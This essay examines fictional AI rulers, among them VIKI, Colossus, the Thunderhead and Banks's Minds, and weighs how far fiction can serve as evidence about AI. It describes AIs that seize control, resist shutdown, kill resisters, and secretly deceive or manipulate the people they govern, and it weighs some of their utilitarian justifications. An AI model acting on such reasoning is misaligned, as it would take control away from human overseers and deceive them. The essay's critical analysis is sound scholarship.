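Nobody in the story can tell whether the Machines fail by their own standard because, as Calvin admits, people don't know what the ultimate good of humanity is. It might require more industry or less, and she thinks the Machines withhold the answer because it would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin finds it wonderful because all wars have become avoidable. According to EBSCO's summary, the Machines have made themselves indispensable in the process.

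Asimov was closer to Calvin. Googe's (2017) thesis describes him as defending technology's power to prevent conflict, even after the Second World War. In a 1976 discussion published in *A Conversation with Isaac Asimov* (Ingersoll, 1987), he said that robots intelligent enough to replace people should do so, because humans have no "divine right to the top rung". But he also warned against assuming that an author believes the point of a story, citing his own "That Thou Art Mindful of Him", which he wrote to get around the Three Laws. In it, two robots learn to judge whose orders deserve most weight by each person's intelligence and character. They never have to break the Laws, because they conclude that they themselves are the human beings who matter most and so change who the Laws protect.

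### From each human being to humanity

Asimov named the extended rule in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985). The robot Daneel proposes a Zeroth Law, which takes priority over the First Law and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, by doing nothing, to let humanity come to harm. His friend Giskard, a robot that can read and adjust minds, applies it when a human enemy of Earth plans to make the planet's crust slowly radioactive. Giskard lets this happen because he expects it to push people to leave Earth and settle the galaxy. He isn't certain that he is right, and the strain of acting against the First Law without that certainty destroys him.

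The First Law works like a right that each person holds. A robot that obeys it may still have to choose between two people in danger, but it can't justify harm to one person by a larger total benefit. The Zeroth Law replaces these individual protections with a collective goal, which requires adding up harms and benefits across people. It includes no formula for doing so and doesn't specify how many generations to count, which matters a great deal to the people who have to leave Earth.

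In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set many thousands of years later, Daneel admits that he never learned to apply the law reliably, because a robot can estimate an injury to a particular human being but humanity is an abstraction. He therefore helped found Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share a single mind. If all of humanity became one organism like this, a robot could tell whether it was being harmed. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one person, and Daneel is trying to turn humanity into a society that really is one.

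The film *I, Robot* (2004) takes little from Asimov's book except the Laws and some names, but it uses the same step from protecting individuals to protecting humanity. VIKI, a robot manufacturer's central computer, observes that people ask robots to keep them safe yet wage wars and poison the Earth. It concludes that protecting humanity means sacrificing some humans and some of everyone's freedom. It controls the company's newest household robots, which order people to stay indoors and attack those who resist.

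VIKI compares people to children, which suggests paternalism, but the people its robots kill do not benefit. Its argument is mostly about preventing harm to others, as when people face a shared danger. The film never shows whether the plan would have saved more lives than it took, because the heroes destroy VIKI first. Still, VIKI seems to have chosen its methods badly by its own standard. The Machines follow nearly the same rule and provoke no revolt, since hardly anyone notices what they are doing.

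An earlier scene is a better test of aggregation. Two cars sink into a river, and a robot rescues the detective Spooner and leaves a 12-year-old girl to drown because it puts his chance of survival at 45 per cent and hers at 11. Spooner thinks a person would have known to save the child. Counting years of life instead of lives wouldn't change the robot's choice. If she could expect 70 more years and he could expect 45, rescuing her would save 7.7 years on average (0.11 × 70), and rescuing him would save about 20 (0.45 × 45). Spooner must therefore think that a child has a claim that doesn't depend on either total, or that nobody should decide such rescues by calculation. Many viewers will share his reaction, but the robot's choice would save more people if rescuers often faced the same situation.

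### The Thunderhead

Neal Shusterman's Arc of a Scythe novels, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), describe a much better ruler. The Thunderhead is an AI that grew out of cloud computing and has replaced the world's governments. Its purpose is to look after humanity, and it has ended war, poverty and disease. Its hospitals revive people who die in accidents. It talks to anyone who wants to, and most people are fond of it.

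The Thunderhead has no power over permanent death. To limit the population, an order of humans called scythes chooses people to kill, and the law forbids the Thunderhead to interfere with scythes or even speak to them. The founders thought that people should keep the responsibility for killing. The handover to the Thunderhead therefore excludes the decision that people would probably most fear leaving to a machine.

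The Thunderhead is lenient with people who object to its rule. It labels persistent troublemakers "unsavory", watches them more closely and withholds some privileges, but it also provides clubs where they can start fights and feel like rebels. In Texas it enforces hardly any laws, so people who dislike its usual government can move there. These arrangements are kinder than brain surgery, but they also make rebellion harmless, and an unsavory who starts a fight in one of the clubs is still doing what the Thunderhead planned for.

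The plot depends on this limit. A scythe named Goddard, who enjoys killing, rises to power and removes the quota on how many people scythes may kill. The Thunderhead sees this and has the means to stop him, but it obeys the law. It also looks for ways around the law, such as allowing a young man named Greyson Tolliver to learn enough to save two scythes from assassination without telling him to do so. After a catastrophe kills the scythes' leaders, it declares everyone except Greyson unsavory and stops speaking to them. It keeps the power and hospitals running, but people who have asked it for advice all their lives can no longer do so.

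By its own standard, then, the Thunderhead fails the people Goddard kills because it keeps its promise not to interfere with the scythes. The founders could have prevented this by giving it control of death as well, but that would also have removed the last important decision that people made for themselves, and left them with no protection if the Thunderhead ever went wrong. The founders' mistake may have been to free the scythes from the Thunderhead's control without putting an effective human check in its place.

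Scythe Curie, one of the most respected scythes in Shusterman's novels, also complains that the art of her time is lifeless compared with art from the age when everybody died. People are safe and mostly cheerful, but little they do seems to matter to them. Williamson's Sledge says something similar about art under the humanoids, which forbid far more than the Thunderhead does. These losses may therefore come partly from safety itself, and a ruler that coerced nobody might still cause them.

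### The Culture

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), about thirty trillion people live on starships and enormous artificial worlds run by AIs called Minds. Nobody has to work, and people normally live for 350 to 400 years. Banks described how this society works in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994). The Minds' designers, nearly always other Minds, make them want to live, to understand things and to enjoy thinking. The designers expect the Minds to cooperate with people, but give them no overriding directive.

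Politics in Banks's Culture consists of referendums. Anyone can propose a vote on anything, and everyone affected, human or machine, has one vote. Banks concedes that machines usually carry out the decisions, with humans serving in rotation as little more than liaison officers. On a starship there is less to vote on, though even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" to requests for a detour or a bigger park. The human passengers aren't needed to run the ship, and he puts their status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". One vote is a very poor measure of the power of a Mind that runs a world of billions.

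The Culture has manners instead of laws, and people enforce them by not inviting offenders to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a "slap-drone", a robot that follows him for life to make sure he never kills again. Unlike the humanoids, the drone leaves his mind as it is, and it protects other people from someone who has already killed. Would-be tyrants usually end up playing elaborate games in virtual reality, much as the Thunderhead's rebels go to their clubs.

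People who still object can leave for another civilisation. They lose access to the Culture's technology, and its diplomatic service, Contact, makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals. Someone used to instant medical care would give up a lot by leaving, but unlike Hume's man on the ship, she could leave without dying. People can also move within the Culture, to a ship or world run by a different Mind. At times as many as a tenth of its citizens are travelling. Whole communities can leave too. When the Culture voted to fight the Idirans, a warlike religious species, the minority that wanted peace broke away with millions of ships and hundreds of artificial worlds.

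Banks clearly likes the Culture, but he acknowledges that its people don't have everything. He writes that people hate to feel exploited and "also hate to feel useless". In his account, the Culture's humans would find mere enjoyment rather empty, so they need Contact's good works in other civilisations to feel useful at second hand. Most of them will never work for Contact. Someone who votes for a programme of aid may have reason to be proud of it, but less reason if the Minds would have run it just as well without her.

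The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* also points out that a Mind monitors every inhabitant to ensure contentment. According to Fetlińska's *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, scholars have debated how politically consistent the Culture is, focusing on the novel *Excession* (1996). In it, a group of Minds secretly tricks a cruel alien species into starting a war so that the Culture will have to defeat and reform it. Citizens are supposed to decide such things by referendum, but they know nothing about the plan. Banks also has Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas*, argue against the Culture. Horza fights for the Idirans because he would rather live under religious fanatics than under machines.

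### Exit, limits and restraint

The rulers portrayed favourably seem better than the humanoids because they leave people a way out, accept limits or hold back. Any judgement of them should depend on what would happen if they changed their minds.

| Ruler | Way out | Limit on its power | What upholds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | None: they spread to every human planet | The inventor's immunity | Nothing, once he threatens the Directive |
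| Machines | None | Executives may ignore their instructions | Nothing: the Machines plan for disobedience |
| VIKI | None | The Three Laws | VIKI's own reading of them |
| Thunderhead | A region with hardly any laws | No interference with scythes | Its own respect for the law |
| Minds | Another Mind's world, or another civilisation | Referendums and a taboo on reading thoughts | The disapproval of other Minds |

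Williamson couldn't simply have let people in his story opt out of the humanoids' rule. If Sledge asked the humanoids to leave one planet alone for people who wanted to take risks, they would refuse because the people there would get hurt. A ruler will let people opt out only if it accepts that a person's choice can count for more than her safety, and a ruler that accepts this lacks most of what makes the humanoids frightening.

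The Thunderhead's limit is stricter than anything in the Culture, but nobody could enforce it. The scythes can't switch the Thunderhead off, so people depend on its good character just as Pettit's slave depends on a kindly master. The Culture does slightly better because its many Minds watch one another. In *Excession*, a ship that reads people's thoughts without permission becomes an outcast, and the other Minds call it by an obscene nickname instead of its chosen name. Adelstein hopes for a similar check when he proposes dividing power among several AI systems. But Minds also conspire in the same novel's secret war plot, and the people they rule would have trouble finding out.

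The freedom to leave has the same weakness. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone tempts Gurgeh, a famous game player, to cheat in a match and then blackmails him with a recording of it. The blackmail pushes him to accept a mission to a brutal empire that chooses its ruler by a game, and his success there helps bring the empire down. At the end the reader learns, but Gurgeh does not, that the drone was working for the Culture's secret service. He was free to leave the Culture at any time, but he didn't know that it had manipulated him, which would have been a reason to leave.

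## Fictional AI rulers that sacrifice people for order, and what stories can show

The Culture deceives people like Gurgeh, but it doesn't kill its own citizens to keep order. The rulers in four other works kill, drug or imprison people for collective goals that sound reasonable: preventing war, keeping a sealed city alive, ending conflict and want, and stopping crime before it happens.

### Colossus

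At the start of D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which Joseph Sargent filmed in 1970, the American president gives a computer named Colossus permanent control of the country's nuclear weapons because he expects a machine without emotions to make the world safer. Its designers have protected it so well against attack that even they can't switch it off. In the novel, the chief designer, Charles Forbin, doubts that any machine should have this much power, but the president ignores him.

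Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and the two begin to exchange messages that no human can follow. When the governments cut the link, each computer fires a nuclear missile at the other's country. In the film, the governments restore the link too late to save a town in Siberia. The computers then merge, have several scientists killed, and announce that they control the world.

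In a broadcast, Colossus offers humanity either "the peace of plenty and content" or the peace of the unburied dead. It argues that people built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It has killed thousands to establish control, but it expects this to save millions. It promises to end famine and disease, and it dismisses the loss of freedom as the loss of only "the emotion of pride". It adds that people are better off ruled by Colossus than by one another.

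Someone who only counts lives should take this argument seriously. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people, the expected loss would be 5 million lives a year, or about 14,000 a day. A ruler that removed the risk would make up for several thousand deaths within a day.

The argument is much weaker on whether those deaths were necessary. Colossus destroys the Siberian town because people have disconnected a cable, not because anyone has started a war. It later blows up two missiles in their silos to punish both governments for trying to disarm it. Dismantling all the missiles would also prevent nuclear war, but Colossus needs them to make people obey. Like Hobbes's sovereign, it offers protection in return for obedience, but by the end it is the main danger people face.

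Colossus's justification also changes. In the film, it orders the 500,000 inhabitants of Crete to leave so that it can build a larger computer there. It defends this order, which has little to do with preventing war, by pointing to the knowledge that the new machine will produce. When it tells Forbin that people will come to love it, he answers "Never!", whereas the novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

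### Logan's Run

In Michael Anderson's film *Logan's Run* (1976), the descendants of people who survived war, overpopulation and pollution live under domes in 2274. A computer runs their city and provides everything they need. At 30 they must enter Carrousel, a public ceremony that kills them, though they believe it gives them a chance of being reborn. Police called Sandmen hunt down anyone who runs away. The film takes its premise from a 1967 novel by William F. Nolan and George Clayton Johnson, in which people die at 21.

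The rule is supposed to keep the population in balance with its resources, but the city could do this without killing anyone. Suppose it holds 30,000 people. If everyone dies at 30, it needs 1,000 births a year to stay the same size, and if everyone lived to 75, it would need only 400. But if the city stopped the killings and cut births to 400 straight away, no one would die for 45 years, and the population would grow to 48,000 before it shrank again. To avoid any growth, the city would have to go 45 years without any births. This gives a sealed city with no spare room some reason not to drop the rule overnight, but not a reason to keep it forever.

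Adding up welfare gives little reason to condemn the rule. The city has 30,000 living people with or without it, so if every year of life is equally good, the totals are the same. If people enjoy their twenties more than their seventies, killing them at thirty produces more welfare. A utilitarian can object that the killings cause fear and grief, but the belief in rebirth removes much of both, so the lie makes the rule look better by utilitarian standards. A more direct objection is that welfare belongs to separate persons. Somebody who dies at thirty loses 45 years, and giving those years to a new child doesn't compensate her.

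Nobody in the city checks whether the rule is still necessary. Logan, a Sandman, learns from the computer that 1,056 runners are missing and may have reached a refuge called Sanctuary. That many survivors would be good evidence that people can live outside, but the computer orders him to find Sanctuary and destroy it. He discovers that Sanctuary doesn't exist. A robot called Box has been catching runners on their way out. Its job was to freeze seafood for the city, and when the seafood stopped arriving, it froze people instead. Beyond the city, Logan finds green countryside and an old man who lives with his cats in the ruins of Washington. When Logan tells the computer under interrogation that there is no Sanctuary, it can't reconcile this with what it expects and breaks down.

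### This Perfect Day

Everyone in Ira Levin's novel *This Perfect Day* (1970) believes that a computer called UniComp, or Uni, runs the world. It decides where people live, what work they do, whom they marry and whether they may have children. People wear bracelets that they must touch to scanners, and every month they receive drugs that keep them calm and cooperative. Uni kills them with an overdose at about 62. Since a few die at 61 or 63, people assume this is the natural human lifespan. In return for this control, they have no war or hunger, and hardly any crime or disease.

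The hero, nicknamed Chip, learns to avoid his drugs and escapes to Mallorca, where he finds other escapees. He leads an attack on Uni, but one of his companions betrays the group and takes them to a luxurious city underneath the computer. Wei, a founder of the system whom the public believes to be dead, lives there with a group called the programmers. They had arranged for rebels to escape to islands such as Mallorca, and they recruit anyone clever enough to come back and attack.

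Uni administers the world for Wei, who alone may change its program, so it isn't an AI ruler. The programmers don't take the drugs or die at 62, and Wei has had his head transplanted onto a series of young bodies. These exemptions undermine the justification for the system more than any of Chip's arguments do. Sarah Conly could say that a lawmaker who bans cigarettes gives them up too, and so doesn't put himself above anyone, but Wei can't say the same about the drugs. Before he dies, Wei admits that he enjoys being in control, and Chip concludes that everything else Wei told him was self-deception.

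Chip also overrides someone for her own good. He kidnaps Lilac, whom he loved before treatment made them both docile again, and she fights him until her drugs wear off. She then remembers the islands and goes with him willingly. Her agreement once she can think clearly is what a defender of idealised consent would hope for, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then she is alone with her kidnapper and can't safely go home.

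### Psycho-Pass

In the Japanese animated series *Psycho-Pass*, which first aired in 2012, a network called the Sibyl System governs Japan. Street scanners measure people's mental states, and Sibyl gives everyone a "crime coefficient", a score for how likely they are to commit a crime. Police can detain anyone who scores above 100. Their guns fire only if Sibyl approves, and the shots are lethal for people with much higher scores.

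In the first episode, a man kidnaps and rapes a woman, and the terror raises her score so high that the police may shoot her. Akane Tsunemori, an inspector on her first day, stops a colleague from shooting the woman and talks to her until her score falls. The scanner evidently can't distinguish a distressed person from a dangerous one. It makes the opposite mistake with Shogo Makishima, whose score stays low even as he commits murder. Other criminals later wear helmets that copy the scores of calm people nearby.

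Sibyl would have trouble discovering how often it is wrong. Suppose it detains 1,000 people in a year, of whom 50 would have hurt somebody. The streets become safer, and none of the 1,000 commits a crime because they are all locked up. No record identifies the 950 who were harmless. If only five had been dangerous, the files on all 1,000 would look the same. To measure the error, the government would have to leave a random sample of high scorers free and count the crimes they committed, which it would probably find unacceptable.

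Sibyl consists of human brains, taken from people like Makishima whom the scanners cannot judge, but the public thinks it is an impartial machine. It invites Makishima to join, and he refuses. When Akane learns the truth, she helps keep it secret because she thinks society still needs Sibyl, though she tells it that somebody will switch it off one day. She hates the system, but she makes the choice Sidgwick described, hiding the truth from people because they are better off not knowing.

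In the second season (2014), a man whom surgeons assembled from many people's bodies forces Sibyl to accept that a group can have a crime coefficient. Sibyl is a group of brains, so it has one too, and it destroys some of those brains to lower its score. It now applies the rule to itself, but it still decides alone what the rule is.

### Failures of the machine and of its masters

These rulers fail in five ways, and a better machine would prevent only some of these failures. For each one, it helps to ask whether the machine did what the people in charge intended.

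| Failure | Clearest case | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|
| A target taken literally | Colossus prevents war but doesn't count its own attacks | The machine's, made permanent by its masters |
| A target that outlives its reason | The domed city kills people at thirty although they could live outside | Mainly its founders', who required no review |
| Hidden human rulers | Wei governs through Uni | The masters' |
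| No appeal | Sibyl's score can get a crime victim shot | The masters', though the error is the machine's |
| Success that readers find intolerable | Uni's people are peaceful and content | The masters', if anyone's |

Colossus carries out its instructions in a way the president never intended. Software often does this, and the error became a catastrophe only because he had given up the power to correct it. The domed city's computer, by contrast, seems to do exactly what its founders wanted. They are long dead, and nobody alive thinks of the rule as something people chose. The founders could have required a fresh vote every ten years, or an expedition outside to see whether the land had recovered.

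In *This Perfect Day*, Uni works very well, and making it more capable or obedient would only have strengthened Wei's position. Several proposals for AI rule depend on the system being aligned, and the novel illustrates why it matters whose aims the system serves.

Sibyl is harder to classify because the people who run the machine are also its components. It mistakes a traumatised woman for a criminal, an ordinary measurement error that any scanner would sometimes make. The error nearly kills her because the rules don't let her dispute the score before the police fire. A simple appeal would be enough, since a few minutes' conversation brings her score down. Australians who received false Robodebt notices could at least go to a tribunal.

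A fictional AI ruler can also fail by achieving its goal and producing a society that readers find intolerable. This is a different kind of failure, because repairing the machine wouldn't help. Like Williamson's humanoids, Levin's Uni gives people safety and contentment, so a reader who objects is rejecting that goal or what people give up for it. But most of Levin's characters would say that they were happy, and somebody who had lived through a famine might knowingly accept the drugs. To say that Uni fails, a reader has to argue that a good life requires something besides peace and contentment, such as making one's own choices.

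### Stories as evidence

All four rulers are imaginary, so they are not evidence of how real AI systems would behave. LessWrong's *Generalization from Fictional Evidence* describes the fallacy of drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, coined the phrase in a 2003 talk and explained it in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

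Yudkowsky argues that even a careful science-fiction writer is not forecasting. A forecaster can give an event a 30 per cent chance or admit that she doesn't know, but a novelist has to decide what happens. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero has a 30 per cent chance of carrying a titanium sword and a 20 per cent chance of carrying a crowbar. Every detail that makes a story more vivid also makes it less likely to come true. If a plot depends on ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent.

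He also thinks stories lead people to start with a specific future before they have a reason to single it out. He calls the future in the film *The Matrix*, where machines keep people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". Each bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits would pick out one future from about 10^30. Someone who begins by asking whether AI will put people in capsules has skipped nearly all the reasoning needed to choose that future over the others.

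A film can mislead people even when they know it is fiction. Yudkowsky reports that when he asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they reply that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it had happened on another planet. He once made a similar mistake in a discussion about whether brain implants would make people cleverer. Someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has implants but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character didn't exist. He accepts that a writer's choices may be some evidence of what the writer expects, but thinks people should then examine the writer's reasons.

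The choice of which stories to tell introduces another error. Suppose that one in ten of the AI rulers writers think up is a tyrant. If 80 per cent of the ideas about tyrants become novels but only 5 per cent of the ideas about good rulers do, because a contented population makes a dull plot, then

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64,

so 64 per cent of the novels will be about tyrants. A reader who counted them would overestimate even how often writers imagine tyrants, and what writers imagine is already a poor guide to what engineers will build.

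The need for conflict can make plots too hopeful as well as too gloomy. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever end with humanity dying out without warning, since that would be less fun to watch than heroes fighting off robots. Fictional AI rulers usually have a weakness that a brave person can find. The computer that runs Logan's city breaks down when it interrogates him, and Chip destroys Uni with explosives. Colossus is unusual because nobody finds a way to beat it, at least in the first book.

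Stories about tyrants also tend to end when the tyrant falls, so they don't test the best argument for keeping it, which is that people would be worse off without it. At the end of *Logan's Run*, thousands of people who have never grown food stand outside a ruined city. At the end of *This Perfect Day*, Chip has destroyed the computer that organised the whole world's work, and flies home to his family. Readers don't learn how many people starve in either story. Jones did write about the aftermath of his computer's fall in *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the third book of his trilogy. The Martians who helped to disable Colossus reveal that they want half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity, and people have lost their best defence without Colossus. Jones could make the same revolt look heroic or disastrous by choosing what happened next, which is a good reason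 not to treat his novels as evidence about revolts.

### Hypothetical good rulers

Scott Alexander expects readers to treat his perfectly aligned candidate for president as a character in a fable, who must turn out to be evil or have a flaw that cancels its virtues. He thinks this habit is too cynical. Immanuel Kant wrote that nothing straight was ever made from the crooked timber of humanity, and Alexander replies that a machine can cut wood to within a fraction of a millimetre.

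He is right that refusing to answer avoids a real question about values, and a reader who just predicts a twist hasn't answered it. Readers who would reject the candidate even if it were everything he describes must think that something other than good government matters, such as having human beings in charge, while those who would accept it have no objection in principle to AI rulers.

But history also gives people reason to be suspicious, since real rulers have often seemed admirable until they had power, and an AI might do the same. A reader can consistently say she would vote for the candidate Alexander describes but never for a real one, because she could not know that it matched the description. His thought experiment has the same limit as the fables he complains about. He made his AI good, just as Jones made the one in *Colossus* frightening, and neither choice is evidence of which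 kind people would get.

### Stories as thought experiments

Defenders of fiction can accept everything Yudkowsky says about forecasting and still think that stories teach something. In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, Ursula K. Le Guin described science fiction as a thought experiment meant to describe the present world, not to predict the future. The philosopher Noël Carroll argued in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002) that many works of literature are thought experiments like those philosophers use. Scanlon's transmitter room example is useful even though Jones's accident never took place, because it makes people notice what they believe about adding up small benefits.

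A story can provide a counterexample to a general claim. Anyone who claims that a ruler deserves obedience if it prevents war has to explain what is wrong with Colossus. One story is enough to raise the problem, even an improbable one, but it can't show how often the problem would arise, and it has to be coherent. If a scanner could never detect a state of mind that predicts crime, for example, Sibyl would be a poor counterexample to any claim about real policing.

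A novel can help readers find out what they value, and it has an advantage over a philosopher's short example because it must show daily life in detail. A philosopher who describes a society of drugged, contented people lists the costs she has thought of. Levin had to get his characters through whole days, so he had to decide what they eat, what they call one another and what happens when a child wants something. His society has only four names for men and four for women, and Chip's counsellor teaches him that deciding for oneself is selfish. Some readers may find that the names bother them more than the drugs do, which they probably wouldn't have guessed from a summary.

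Novels usually change too many things at once to work well as experiments, though. Uni's world has compulsory drugs, death at 62 and a secret tyrant, Wei, so a reader's disgust doesn't show which of these she objects to. She could find out by imagining one version of the book in which Wei really is dead and Uni runs the world without human masters, and another in which Wei is alive but people can refuse the drugs. If she dislikes the version without Wei just as much, the hidden ruler was not her main objection. Levin's revelation about Wei improves the ending but makes this comparison harder, because readers can blame everything on a villain and never decide what they think of a safe, sedated world with no secret ruler.

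Stories also give more weight to some people's interests than to others'. A novelist can describe the old woman whom Uni kills, but can hardly describe the particular people who would have died in a war that didn't happen, because nobody knows who they are. Colossus's victims have names and relatives, but the millions it claims to save appear only as a number in a speech. So fiction is good at conveying Rawls's point that people are separate, but bad at giving large numbers of people their due weight. A reader who has just finished *Colossus* should probably be a little suspicious of how obvious the machine's wickedness seems. She may still be right to condemn it, but she should check whether her reasons would still hold if the people it saved had names too.

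### Whether stories change attitudes to AI

Even bad evidence can influence people. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI at the University of Cambridge, examined some 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for a paper of 2019, *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*. They grouped what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People hope that AI will let them live much longer, and fear that they will lose their humanity in the process.
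- People hope that it will free them from work, and fear that it will make them unnecessary.
- People hope that it will satisfy their desires, and fear that they will stop needing one another.
- People hope that it will give them power over others, and fear that it will turn against them.

Cave and Dihal argue that the hopes are unstable, because pursuing one creates the conditions for the matching fear. *Colossus* fits this well, since the president wants a weapon that nobody can interfere with and then can't interfere with it himself. *This Perfect Day* fits less well, because Uni never turns against Wei. He gets the power he hoped for, and everyone else has reason to be afraid.

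Cave, Dihal and Kate Coughlan then asked a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom about these eight ideas. Respondents were more excited than concerned about only two of them, the hopes that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. The survey results suggest that the public worries about much the same things as novelists do, but not that people got their worries from novels, since writers may equally have chosen themes that already frightened their readers.

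Surveys that measure how much fiction people watch can't fully solve this problem. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) used survey data to test whether news, science fiction and conversations about technology influence attitudes to AI. Later researchers cite the study as evidence that watching science fiction predicts those attitudes. In the preliminary results of *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, people who had seen more films with robots in them had more positive attitudes to robots. *Wall-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man*, which all have likeable robots, seemed to help. But people who already like robots are also more likely to watch films about them, so the correlation doesn't show that the films changed their attitudes.

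Researchers can rule out that explanation by assigning people a film to watch. In one experiment, psychologists showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a film without one. Those who saw the robot film came away with a clearer idea of what humanoid robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more personally connected to such robots, and those who felt connected were more willing to buy or use one. The results were much the same two weeks later. However, the researchers controlled only which film people saw, so the links between a clearer idea, feeling connected and willingness to buy or use a robot are still correlations. Wanting to own or use a robot is also very different from wanting one in government, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with a film about an AI ruler.

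Frightening films may influence opinion about autonomous weapons less than people assume. Researchers who surveyed Americans about these weapons reported in Good Authority that opponents mostly gave moral and tactical reasons. The researchers concluded that opposition came mainly from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves, and that a passing reference to *The Terminator* has little effect on people unless they are already deeply immersed in science fiction. This evidence doesn't rule out a less obvious influence, because someone can worry about losing control of a weapon without remembering which film first gave her the idea.

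Journalists use the same image. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* quotes Emilia Javorsky, who directs a programme on the future at an institute concerned with AI risk, as recalling that at first every article about the institute's work "had a Terminator in it". The article also reports that a growing number of AI experts want to use fiction to imagine futures in which algorithms don't destroy the planet. Such stories could widen the range of futures that people think about, which would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that borrowed fictions stop people from using their own imaginations. But if the aim is to make the public more optimistic, stories about kind robots are no better as evidence of how AI will behave than stories about murderous ones.
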